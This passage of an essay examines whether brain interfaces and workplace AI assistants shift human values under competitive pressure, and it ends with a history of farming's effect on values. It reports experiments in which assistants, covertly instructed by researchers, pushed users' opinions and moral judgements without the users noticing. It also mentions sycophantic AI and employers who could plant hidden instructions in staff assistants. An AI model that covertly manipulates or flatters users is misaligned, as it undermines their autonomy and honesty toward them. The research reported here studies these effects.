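Some people in the industry think healthy people will need brain interfaces even if the devices give them no advantage at work. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Altman argued that humans will either create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so it is better for humans and AI to be on one team. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds directing what people do and feel, and that it might involve electrodes or just close friendship with a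 chatbot.

Musk puts more weight on speed. Fortune reported that he describes Neuralink's long-term aim as a closer symbiosis between people and AI, achieved by increasing how much a person can communicate. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published in October, turns this into an argument about alignment. AI systems are getting more capable, but people still direct them through keyboards and screens. Pugnet calls this mismatch "the bandwidth problem" and considers two solutions. Alignment by control restrains AI from outside, and Pugnet expects it to hold for only a few years. Alignment by integration connects human values and intentions to the machine through brain interfaces, which would also give AI developers brain data for training their systems. Pugnet thinks only integration can last and that people have only a brief time to set its terms.

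The argument works only if communication is what limits human control. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and playing video games. If they are right, Arbaugh is already near the limit, and a faster connection would go mostly unused while its owner decided what to do. Supervising an AI system that produces a thousand pages an hour is hard because someone has to understand the pages. Pugnet hopes that interfaces will eventually increase the bandwidth of the mind itself, but no implant has yet done so.

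If control of AI will hold for only a few years, one healthy recipient by 2030 is too late and too few. Integration also doesn't remove the need for control. If nobody can make an AI system safe from the outside, it seems reckless to connect it to people's brains, particularly through a device that can stimulate them.

The competitive argument may be the strongest part of the case. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* supports the merge, expects it to rely mainly on devices that need no surgery, and argues that augmentation is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will bring about. The essay hopes that people will be able to opt out but doubts that market forces alone would let them. It therefore describes indirect coercion even though it favors the technology.

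### Which side adapts

Pugnet defines phase lock in electronics as a circuit anchoring itself to a master reference to avoid drift. The circuit adjusts to the reference, which stays fixed. For alignment, human values should be the reference, but connecting a brain to a model doesn't make them the reference.

Suppose Ana wants four free evenings a week, and the system connected to her, which its maker trained to maximise output, favours none. Each month Ana moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the system's position, and the system moves a fraction *b* of the way towards hers. They eventually agree on

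4*b* / (*a* + *b*) free evenings.

If Ana moves 10% of the way each month and the system moves 30%, they settle on three evenings. If both move 10%, they settle on two. If the system never moves, Ana ends up with none. In every case the two end up perfectly integrated, and an observer who arrived then would find an AI system whose preferences exactly matched its user's.

Today's implants and their users already adapt to each other, though in skill rather than values. The software adjusts to the user's signals, and the user learns which mental effort moves the cursor. With values, the company that makes the system can choose *b*, for instance by retraining the model every night on what Ana asks for, but nobody chooses *a*. A device that only reads the brain may leave *a* no higher than an ordinary AI assistant would, since the system can still influence her only through what she sees and hears.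 A device that also stimulates her reward system could raise it a great deal, and Mr. B.'s case shows that a person may not recognize such an influence.

Even with *a* fixed at zero, a system that learned Ana's values from her brain and sent nothing back could mistake her impulses for her values, because brain activity isn't labeled as one or the other. A system that learned from Mr. B.'s reward responses would infer a love of Johnny Cash that lasted only until his implant's battery ran down. One that learned from a Parkinson's patient on a dopamine agonist might find no desire stronger than the urge to gamble. Brain data could show what people want at a given moment more accurately than their choices do, but still reveal little about what they think is worth wanting.

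### Who wrote the sentence

Reading implants raise a smaller version of the same problem whenever software guesses what the user means. Speech decoders usually combine brain signals with a language model's estimate of which words are likely. Suppose a man who can't speak tries to tell his brother "I'm not sorry". The signals favour "not" over "so" by 60 to 40, but the language model rates "I'm so sorry" as five times as likely. The odds on "not" are then 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23%, so the device outputs "I'm so sorry" instead.

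He can correct it if the device lets him. But corrections take time, and someone who communicates at 32 words a minute may accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant. Over the years he might come across as more polite and conventional than he is, and his brother would respond to him as if he were. He would be failing to express his values, but the values themselves would not have changed unless he started to live up to the apologies.

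Systems that help with movement also rely on guesses about what the user wants. Contrary Research describes a wearable device from engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, which combines brain signals with an AI model that uses camera images to infer the user's goal. In their 2025 trial, a paralysed man used it to move blocks with a robotic arm, which he couldn't do without the AI's help. The software supplied much of the path, but he decided that the blocks should move, and few people would deny that he moved them.

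It is harder to say who is the author when the software supplies the ends as well. Hyperdimensional imagines an AI system that detects half-formed connections in someone's mind and writes the whole essay in seconds. The person might read it and sincerely think "yes, that's what I meant", without having meant anything so definite. Their approval would be a form of later endorsement, and it is weak evidence if they would have approved of several different essays equally readily. One could test this by having the system write three essays with conflicting conclusions from the same brain data and seeing whether the person can pick out their own. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, think that implants for healthy people raise questions about who we are and ought to be, as well as about privacy and inequality. (AI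 text suggestions on an ordinary screen raise the authorship question without any surgery.)

### Current rules

Most of the law on implants is about medical safety. In the United States, Neuralink can't sell its device until regulators judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, and for a healthy person the benefits would have to be large. But American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the regulator never considered. Healthy people could get implants this way, much as students get stimulants sold for ADHD, though persuading a surgeon would be harder than getting pills from a classmate.

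China put NEO in its highest-risk class of medical devices. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the country's regulator issued principles for classifying brain-computer interfaces, including implants, in June 2026 and gave a second implant a faster route through review the following month. The European Union has gone further on healthy users. Since 2022 it has placed brain stimulators that work through the skull in its highest risk class, even when companies sell them for non-medical purposes. Its AI Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medicine and safety. The ban could rule out some of the uses Ming has in mind.

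Other laws protect the data that devices record. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These laws would restrict a company that sold recordings of Ana's brain, but they would protect her less if a device changed what she wants without sharing its data.

The broadest statement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and advises against any non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It doesn't ask governments to ban enhancement by adults, but it calls for explicit consent and full transparency. It also calls for rules on products that could influence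 behaviour or encourage addiction, which comes closer to addressing value drift than most laws do.

The recommendation isn't binding, and the United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Even where governments follow it, requiring consent protects people better from direct coercion than from indirect coercion. If Bea's firm ordered her to wear a headset, the requirement would give her grounds to refuse. If the firm instead promoted the people who wore one, she would probably sign the consent form, as American pilots did for their go pills.

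## AI assistants that employers expect their staff to use

AI assistants can be used without surgery or a prescription, and some employers now require their staff to use them. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation". Fortune (2025) reported that teams asking for more staff would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. In longer extracts posted by the software developer Willison (2025), Lütke said that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. He wrote of learning to apply AI, "I don't think it's feasible to opt out," and added that employees were welcome to try but would almost certainly stagnate.

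This is direct coercion in Erler's sense. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went further and dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI coding tools. The coercion is conditional as long as people who object can find similar work elsewhere.

*How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries. Of the employees, 60% felt pressured to use AI to boost their productivity, and half said they relied on it too much. Schawbel runs the research firm that produced the survey with GoTo, a software company. Employees who felt pressured may still have been able to refuse, and many may have wanted to use AI anyway, since employees reported that it saved them more than two hours a day.

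Schawbel argues that employers turn the time AI saves into more work, and cites a figure that 54% of managers say AI has directly raised expectations. Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, calls this an "efficiency trap", in which each gain becomes the new baseline. If AI lets an employee finish eight hours of work in six and her firm then raises her workload by a third, she is back to working eight hours. A colleague who refuses to use AI would need ten hours and forty minutes to do the same work.

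### A firm that ordered its engineers to double their output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

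Developers at the firm averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The firm's order to use AI made little difference by itself. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The estimated gain from AI was about 46% by April 2026, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The firm didn't assign the tools at random, so some of this difference may reflect which developers chose to use AI heavily.

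A 46% gain is large enough to create strong pressure to use AI. If Bea makes 20 changes a month without AI and Carl makes 29 with it, a firm that promotes people based on that number will nearly always choose Carl. Most of the developers in the study took up AI, and after February 2026 only 36 were still working without it.

Engineers reached the target without working much more outside normal hours, which went from 7% to 11% of their activity. The average developer was active on about one more day a month. Code review changed more. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The firm later had to undo changes at the same rate as before, so there was no obvious harm, but people were judging less of what their company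 produced.

The study supports claims 1 and 2, that competition creates pressure and that people give in to it. It doesn't test claim 3, because the researchers counted code and reviews but didn't ask developers what they cared about.

### Four kinds of change

An assistant could change Bea in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose it helps her write a recommendation on whether her firm should open on Sundays. She may come to favour Sunday opening, which is a change of opinion, or start to care more about success and less about free time in general, which is a change of values. She may also lose the skill of writing recommendations, so that after a year she struggles to write one alone. And her reports may start to read like everyone else's.

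Only the change in her values could be value drift, though the other changes could lead to it. Someone who can no longer argue a case without help may find it harder to notice that an assistant has left out something they care about.

### Assistants that take sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions, ignore them or ask for new ones.

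People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side in a given sentence. They also moved towards that side in a survey afterwards, where 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which would move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the control group. Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

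Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, followed it up in 2026 with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the follow-up's first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. People may infer what they think from what they have just written.

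In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

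Both teams made their assistants much more one-sided than an ordinary product would be, and measured only short-term effects on single issues. But Jakesch and colleagues needed only a couple of sentences of hidden instructions to create the bias, and an employer that chooses its staff's assistant can usually add instructions of its own. A firm could, for instance, have the assistant speak well of long hours whenever someone drafts a message about workload.

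### Moral judgements and values

The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured something narrower than the title suggests. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

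When the chatbot pushed participants towards strictness, their average ratings rose from 3.2 before the discussion to 4.4 afterwards and 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed others towards leniency, their average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The persistence is striking, but the analysis of the push towards strictness included only 26 people. As in the knapsack trial, extreme scores may also have moved towards the middle by chance, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing, though Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this explanation out. People were rating the same acts they had discussed, so the study shows a lasting change in particular moral opinions. Someone may become more forgiving of one manager's nepotism while still caring about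 fairness as much as before.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested values more directly. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values. The questionnaire groups values into those with a personal focus, such as achievement, power and independence, and those with a social focus, such as tradition and care for others.

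For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of the participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Compared with the people who read the summary, those who had a conversation moved towards a personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Changes in the values of achievement and power accounted for most of this shift.

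Erler's work pill pushes people in this same direction, but here nobody had instructed the models to influence them. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. Most people finished the entire session in about half an hour, so the shift had disappeared within minutes. The conversations may have brought certain considerations to mind for a while without changing people's underlying values. A lasting effect is still possible, because Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

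### When people let the assistant decide

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, such as a sum, but stay in charge of the reasoning. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

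In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With ChatGPT available, people got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. Those who consulted it when it was wrong followed its advice 80% of the time. Having ChatGPT available also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Later experiments added time pressure, or payments for correct answers with immediate feedback, and neither removed the effect.

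Following the assistant could still be sensible. If it is right a fraction *q* of the time, these figures imply an average score of

31.5 + 39.5*q* per cent,

which exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone whenever *q* is above about 36%. A current model would get nearly all such puzzles right, so somebody who always trusted it would do well. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they also consider AI as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, which is a lot to conclude from experiments with puzzles.

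The experiments measured accuracy and confidence while an assistant was available. They did not show that anyone had lost a skill, let alone changed their values. Puzzles also have right answers, so a person who defers too much can find out, but Bea has no such check if she lets an assistant decide how much her Sundays are worth.

Other studies offer evidence of lost skills. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who used AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to students spending less time on mathematics problems and retaining less of what they had learned. It notes that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not led to the same decline, and suggests this is because students using them still did the reasoning themselves.

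Losing a skill needn't affect what someone cares about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who have satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. This is less clear when the lost skill is judgement. Software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described giving up their judgement over what AI was doing and feeling disconnected from their work. The researchers believe that long reliance on AI can erode students' motivation to learn, which leaves them little reason to stop relying on it. A student who no longer wants to understand their own program has changed in a way that matters for claim 3, but interviews with students who already use AI can't show what caused the change.

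Findings about wording are more consistent. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI-assisted writing tends towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. The participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* also used words and ideas from their conversations in their advice. But Rahman and colleagues did not detect any increase in similarity between different people's advice, perhaps because each conversation had developed differently.

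### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experimenters decide what their participants talk about, so Sharma and colleagues studied what people do on their own. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic or on AI safety at universities, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgement distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In severe cases, users do this systematically, for example by saying that they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance.

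Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or 150 to 1,500 in the sample. The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly ended up with a value judgement that wasn't really their own. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had written for them, including people who said "it wasn't me".

Value drift is hard to detect in a single transcript. Someone whose values have changed may be content with the result, like Bea on the work pill, and so not complain. Even someone who regrets the change may not return to tell the assistant. The low rates show that people seldom hand over moral judgement openly, but they don't rule out slower changes.

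Work seems to be among the safer settings. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, including false beliefs and actions that don't fit the user's values, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations about software development. Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average, so ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant is serving them well. This is a problem for developers who train AI systems on ratings.

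Sharma and colleagues also describe how competition could change the values expressed in people's work without changing anyone's own values. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams are more efficient, they will outcompete others even if their work fits human values less well. Suppose Ana loves coarse jokes, but her assistant tones them down in every translation. She leaves them that way because restoring them takes time and her clients want the text by noon. Readers then get politer translations than Ana or the original authors would have chosen. This is value erosion. It would become value drift if a generation that grew up with the polite versions came to prefer them.

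### Whether small effects add up

An office worker may use an assistant every working day for years. Suppose that each day moves Bea's values by *s* points towards work, and that a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades before the next day. The shift will level off at

*s* / *f* points.

If each day adds one point and 90% fades overnight, Bea never moves much more than one point. If only 5% fades, she ends up 20 points from where she started. How long an effect lasts can therefore matter more than how large it is after one session. The formula assumes that each day's push is equally strong, but Bea might stop responding or start to resist.

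The experiments gave different results for *f*. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment the shift faded within minutes, so the effects of daily conversations of that kind should not build up. Teng and colleagues saw no fading over two weeks, but their chatbot argued for a position on specific acts. An ordinary office assistant is probably more like the neutral chatbot, unless somebody has set it up to promote particular views.

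*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of repeated use. In the study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI system for five minutes a day for 28 days. By the end, participants were more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with people, but only if their conversations had turned personal. This change in preference built up over weeks and may also reflect learning, since people who find that a chatbot listens well have good reason to use it again. They may value friendship no less than before, although someone who stops confiding in friends could eventually have fewer of them.

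*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It includes a three-week study of 12 sessions with assistants, some of which flattered their users. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) mentions a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, and notes that the long-term consequences of using AI may differ from what users report at first.

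| Study | What it measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion on one issue, and opinions expressed in writing | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as Dolan reports | Opinion on one issue | Short term only |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral opinions about particular acts | Two weeks later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Values, and similarity of wording | One task later |
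| Shaw and Nave | Accuracy and confidence with AI available | Same session |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that users hand over judgement | No follow-up |
| Shi and colleagues | Preference for AI or people as listeners | 28 days |
| He and colleagues | Output and code review | 28 months of records |

The study with the longest records did not measure attitudes, and the one that measured values most directly followed people for less than an hour. An employer could test claim 3 by running the kind of long trial that stimulants need, giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its teams. This would be easier than with a drug because many firms already introduce software team by team, but teams that don't already use an assistant may soon be hard to find.

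Lasting influence can also be good. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This leaves people better able to act on their values, and it isn't value drift. An assistant could also help with values, by asking Bea what she would miss if she worked on Sundays. The biased autocomplete is more worrying because it shifted the views of people who didn't notice the bias, and shifted them further than reading the same arguments did.

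### Agreements that let workers refuse

In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, the Writers Guild of America won Hollywood screenwriters an explicit right to refuse to use AI software. Under its agreement with the studios, which ran until 1 May 2026, writers could use AI if the studio consented, and studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Studios also could not use an AI-written draft to reduce the pay or credit of the writer who turned it into a script.

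The agreement dealt with direct coercion, but a right to refuse does less to prevent indirect coercion. A writer who delivers in two weeks with AI may still get the next job ahead of one who takes six weeks without it. The requirement for studio consent helped a little, because a studio could keep AI out of a production altogether. So did the minimum numbers of writers that the agreement set for many television series. A studio that has to hire five writers anyway gains less from having each of them work faster, so a staffing minimum reduces the reward for enhancement, as a legal limit on working hours does.

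Other workers would be harder to protect this way. Screenwriters have a strong union that bargains with a small group of large employers. Most software developers have no union, and Ana has dozens of clients who care only about the price and quality of her translations. A right to refuse would also do little to protect engineers at the company that ordered them to double their output, because those who declined the tools could miss the target.

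People who refuse to use AI therefore need goals they can meet without it. Walther proposes that firms limit how much they raise workloads after introducing AI, and Schawbel wants them to return some of the saved time to staff and judge people by the value of their work rather than its volume. These proposals are untested, and a firm that adopted them on its own might lose business to competitors. There is slight evidence that less pressure helps. Some students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* said that relaxed deadlines, together with a lecture and a practical class on working with AI, had helped them start using their own judgement again.

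In two of Shi and colleagues' experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI system, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first asked for a person. An employer who requires an assistant for six months and then makes it optional may therefore find that hardly anyone stops using it. To learn what staff originally wanted, the employer would have to ask them before introducing the assistant.

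## Farming: an earlier technology that spread by competition and changed values

The experiments on AI assistants followed people's attitudes for a month at most, whereas people began cultivating cereals about 12,000 years ago. The history of farming can show whether a technology that spread through competition later changed what people cared about. Farming isn't cognitive enhancement, and no AI systems existed then to follow human values, so its history can't be used to test claim 4, only the rest of the chain.

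### Why farming spread

Early farmers seem to have got less food for an hour's work than foragers did, so ease of getting food probably doesn't explain why farming spread. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared the calories that recent foragers and farmers with hand tools got for an hour's work. The farmers' hours included husking, grinding, and the work of growing grain that was kept for seed or lost in storage. Foraging yielded about 1,660 kilocalories an hour and farming about 1,040, or 63% as much. The figure falls to just under 60% after allowing for bad harvests and the long wait between sowing and eating.

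Most of the likely errors in these figures favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live mainly on land that farmers didn't want. But the comparison rests on a handful of foraging peoples, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance in one of Bowles's two tests.

It could still have made sense to farm a little. Suppose a family's foraging brings in 1,660 kilocalories an hour on average but only 700 in its worst hour. Replacing that worst hour with planting would be a gain. The same reasoning makes it hard to explain why anyone gave up foraging altogether, because the last hours they gave up would have been their most productive.

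Bowles therefore looks to births and weapons to explain why farming spread. Farmers moved around less, which made children easier to raise. They also had reason to arm themselves, because their stores and animals were worth stealing, and they had more fighters. Suppose farmers start as 1% of a region's people and their numbers grow by 0.5% a year while the number of foragers stays the same. Farmers will be the majority after about 920 years, even if no forager takes up farming. Some foragers presumably did, or married into farming villages. Farming feeds more people from the same land, so going back to foraging would have been difficult for, say, a village of 300 in a valley that used to support 30 foragers.

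Researchers still dispute parts of this account. Many early farmers were shorter and sicker than foragers, but Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that the cause may have been living close to one another and to animals, rather than poor harvests. The archaeologist Brian Fagan, quoted in the Associated Press article *Why the switch from foraging to farming?* (2011), called Bowles's ideas "provocative and fascinating" and a useful contribution to a generations-old debate. In a later model, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?*, higher productivity helped farming emerge but wasn't essential.

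Bowles has also argued that ownership was part of the reason people took up farming, according to WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013). Someone who sows a field needs the neighbours to accept that the crop isn't theirs. If Bowles is right, some values may have changed before farming or along with it, rather than because of it.

### Morris on energy and values

Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, thinks the change in values was enormous. Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that people have had three main ways of getting energy, and that each limits which kinds of society can succeed and so which values spread. A LessWrong review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* sets out the differences in detail:

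| | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers and ranks | Strongly opposed | Right and natural | Opposed to inherited rank |
| Men's authority over women | Accepted, but loosely enforced | Strict | Opposed |
| Violence | Often acceptable | Less acceptable | Opposed |
| Chance of a violent death | About 10% | About 5% | 0.7% |

When someone in a foraging society tried to become chief, others joined forces to stop them. Morris explains why farmers came to accept rulers mainly by selection between societies. A farming people that refused to obey anyone couldn't field as large an army as a neighboring kingdom, and would eventually come under its rule. Rigid hierarchy later became a disadvantage for industrial societies because it wasted the talents of most of their people.

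A reader who commented on the review gave a biblical example. The Israelites ask the prophet Samuel for a king, such as the nations around them have. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his army and a tenth of their grain, but they insist. The reader guessed that they wanted an army to match their neighbours'. The story is poor evidence of what happened, but it suggests that people in farming societies could see what they were giving up and why.

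Morris's best evidence is that farming societies on different continents developed similar values. The figures for violence are much weaker evidence. Ancient foragers left only bones and tools, the foragers whom anthropologists have met may not be typical, and almost every generalisation about foragers has an exception.

The historian Jonathan Spence, one of four critics whose replies appear in Morris's book, questioned how well anyone can measure the values of the past. This is a serious problem for farming societies, where most people couldn't write. A peasant who bowed to the landlord may have thought hierarchy was right, or may have been afraid of a beating. If peasants bowed out of fear, farming changed their behaviour more than their values.

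The classicist Richard Seaford attacked as ideology the idea that "each age gets the thought it needs". Such thought may serve some people more than others, as a belief in obedience is more useful to a king than to his slaves. The novelist Margaret Atwood considered what would become of human values if civilisation collapsed. The title of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* indicates that she was concerned with whether some values hold for all time. If any do, a value can help a society outcompete others without being one its members ought to hold. The LessWrong reviewer largely accepts Morris's history but similarly objects that he goes too far in treating what works as what is right.

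Another objection is that ideas sometimes change before the economy does. The reader who mentioned Samuel also argued that religious campaigners turned Britain against slavery in about 50 years, and that abolition may have helped industry grow rather than industry leading to abolition. The reviewer gave slightly less weight to Morris's theory as a result. The order matters because Britons' values did not drift if arguments convinced them to reject slavery.

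### Ploughs and the place of women

Morris's categories are so broad that almost anything could explain the differences between them, so economists and psychologists have compared farming societies with one another. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had made societies less equal. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is hard to combine with looking after small children, particularly when an ox is pulling the plough. She argued that men therefore took over the fields while women worked at home, and people came to believe that women belonged there.

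Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this using a database of 1,265 pre-industrial peoples. They first checked that women had done less of the farm work where people used ploughs. After allowing for differences in climate, livestock and political development, women's share in those societies was 0.88 points lower on a five-point scale, nearly one standard deviation. They then used language maps to estimate how many of each country's present inhabitants descend from plough users.

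Attitudes toward women's work vary widely today, with 3.6% of people in Iceland and 99.6% in Egypt agreeing that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues found that descendants of plough users have less equal views on such questions, and that fewer of the women among them have jobs, own firms or hold political office. Europeans are now fairly egalitarian despite having ploughed for centuries, but in 2000 the United States, most of whose people have European ancestors, ranked only 50th of 156 countries for women's share of national political positions.

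To test whether societies that already wanted women at home were simply quicker to adopt the plough, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for sorghum and millet. Societies on land suited to the first group of cereals were more likely to have ploughed in the past and to have less equal attitudes about gender now, and those attitudes could not have determined which cereals the land suited. The pattern also appeared among children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country under the same laws, so part of the plough's influence persists in people's beliefs long after their families stopped ploughing. The researchers add that history is far from the only influence on these attitudes.

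If enhancement changed values in a similar way, withdrawing the drug or device might not change them back.

### Crops and patience

Farming also rewards people who can wait. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, built a model of how this could make a whole population more patient. To use invented numbers, suppose a forager gets 1.2 units of food in each half of adult life, while a planter gets 1 unit in the first half and 1.6 in the second. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of food, planting is worthwhile for anyone who gives the second half more than

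ln 1.2 / (ln 1.6 − ln 1.2) = 0.63

times the weight of the first. Less patient people go on foraging.

In the model, people have children in the second half of adult life, in proportion to how much food they have. Planters therefore have a third more children than foragers, and they pass on their patience. If one person in ten plants at the start, about two in three will plant after ten generations. Besides this selection, the model includes modification, in which planters become more patient themselves because they see that waiting brings more food.

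Galor and Özak tested the theory on 87 countries. Their main measure was an existing 0-to-100 index of how much a culture values thrift, perseverance and future rewards. They compared it with the calories that each country's land could yield given its climate, rather than with actual harvests, because patient people may be better farmers. Where the potential yield of people's ancestral lands was one standard deviation higher, the index was about 13 points higher, or half a standard deviation. Potential yield had little effect on most other cultural traits, such as trust or individualism.

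Patient people might have moved to fertile land rather than become patient by living there. To test this, the researchers looked at what happened after 1500, when ships began to carry crops such as maize and potatoes between the Americas and the rest of the world. The new crops raised potential yields much more in some places than in others, and they reached people who already lived there. After adjusting for migration between countries, a one-standard-deviation larger gain in potential yield was associated with a further 10 points on the index. This makes it less likely that the link arose because patient people moved to fertile land, though it doesn't show whether people learned patience or patient families had more children.

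### Two state farms in Ningxia

The best way to rule out sorting is for someone else to decide who farms what. In the 1950s the Chinese government founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. They have almost the same weather, but one is low enough to draw water from the Yellow River for rice, while most of the other is too high and grows wheat. The government sent veterans, young people and ordinary citizens to both, with little regard for their experience. When a group of young people arrived from Zhejiang, a rice-growing province, officials split them almost equally between the farms.

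Rice needs about twice as much labour as wheat, and rice farmers have to share irrigation, so they depend more on their neighbours. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 people on the two farms to see whether this had affected them:

- In one task, people drew circles for themselves and their relatives. Wheat farmers drew themselves larger in comparison with their relatives than rice farmers did. The gap was about two-thirds of that between Britain and Japan in earlier research. When people drew friends instead, there was no significant difference.
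- In another, they imagined business deals with an honest or dishonest friend or stranger, and could pay to reward or punish them. Rice farmers favoured the friend by about $24 more than wheat farmers did, roughly half the gap between Singapore and the United States. Most of this came from punishing the stranger more harshly.
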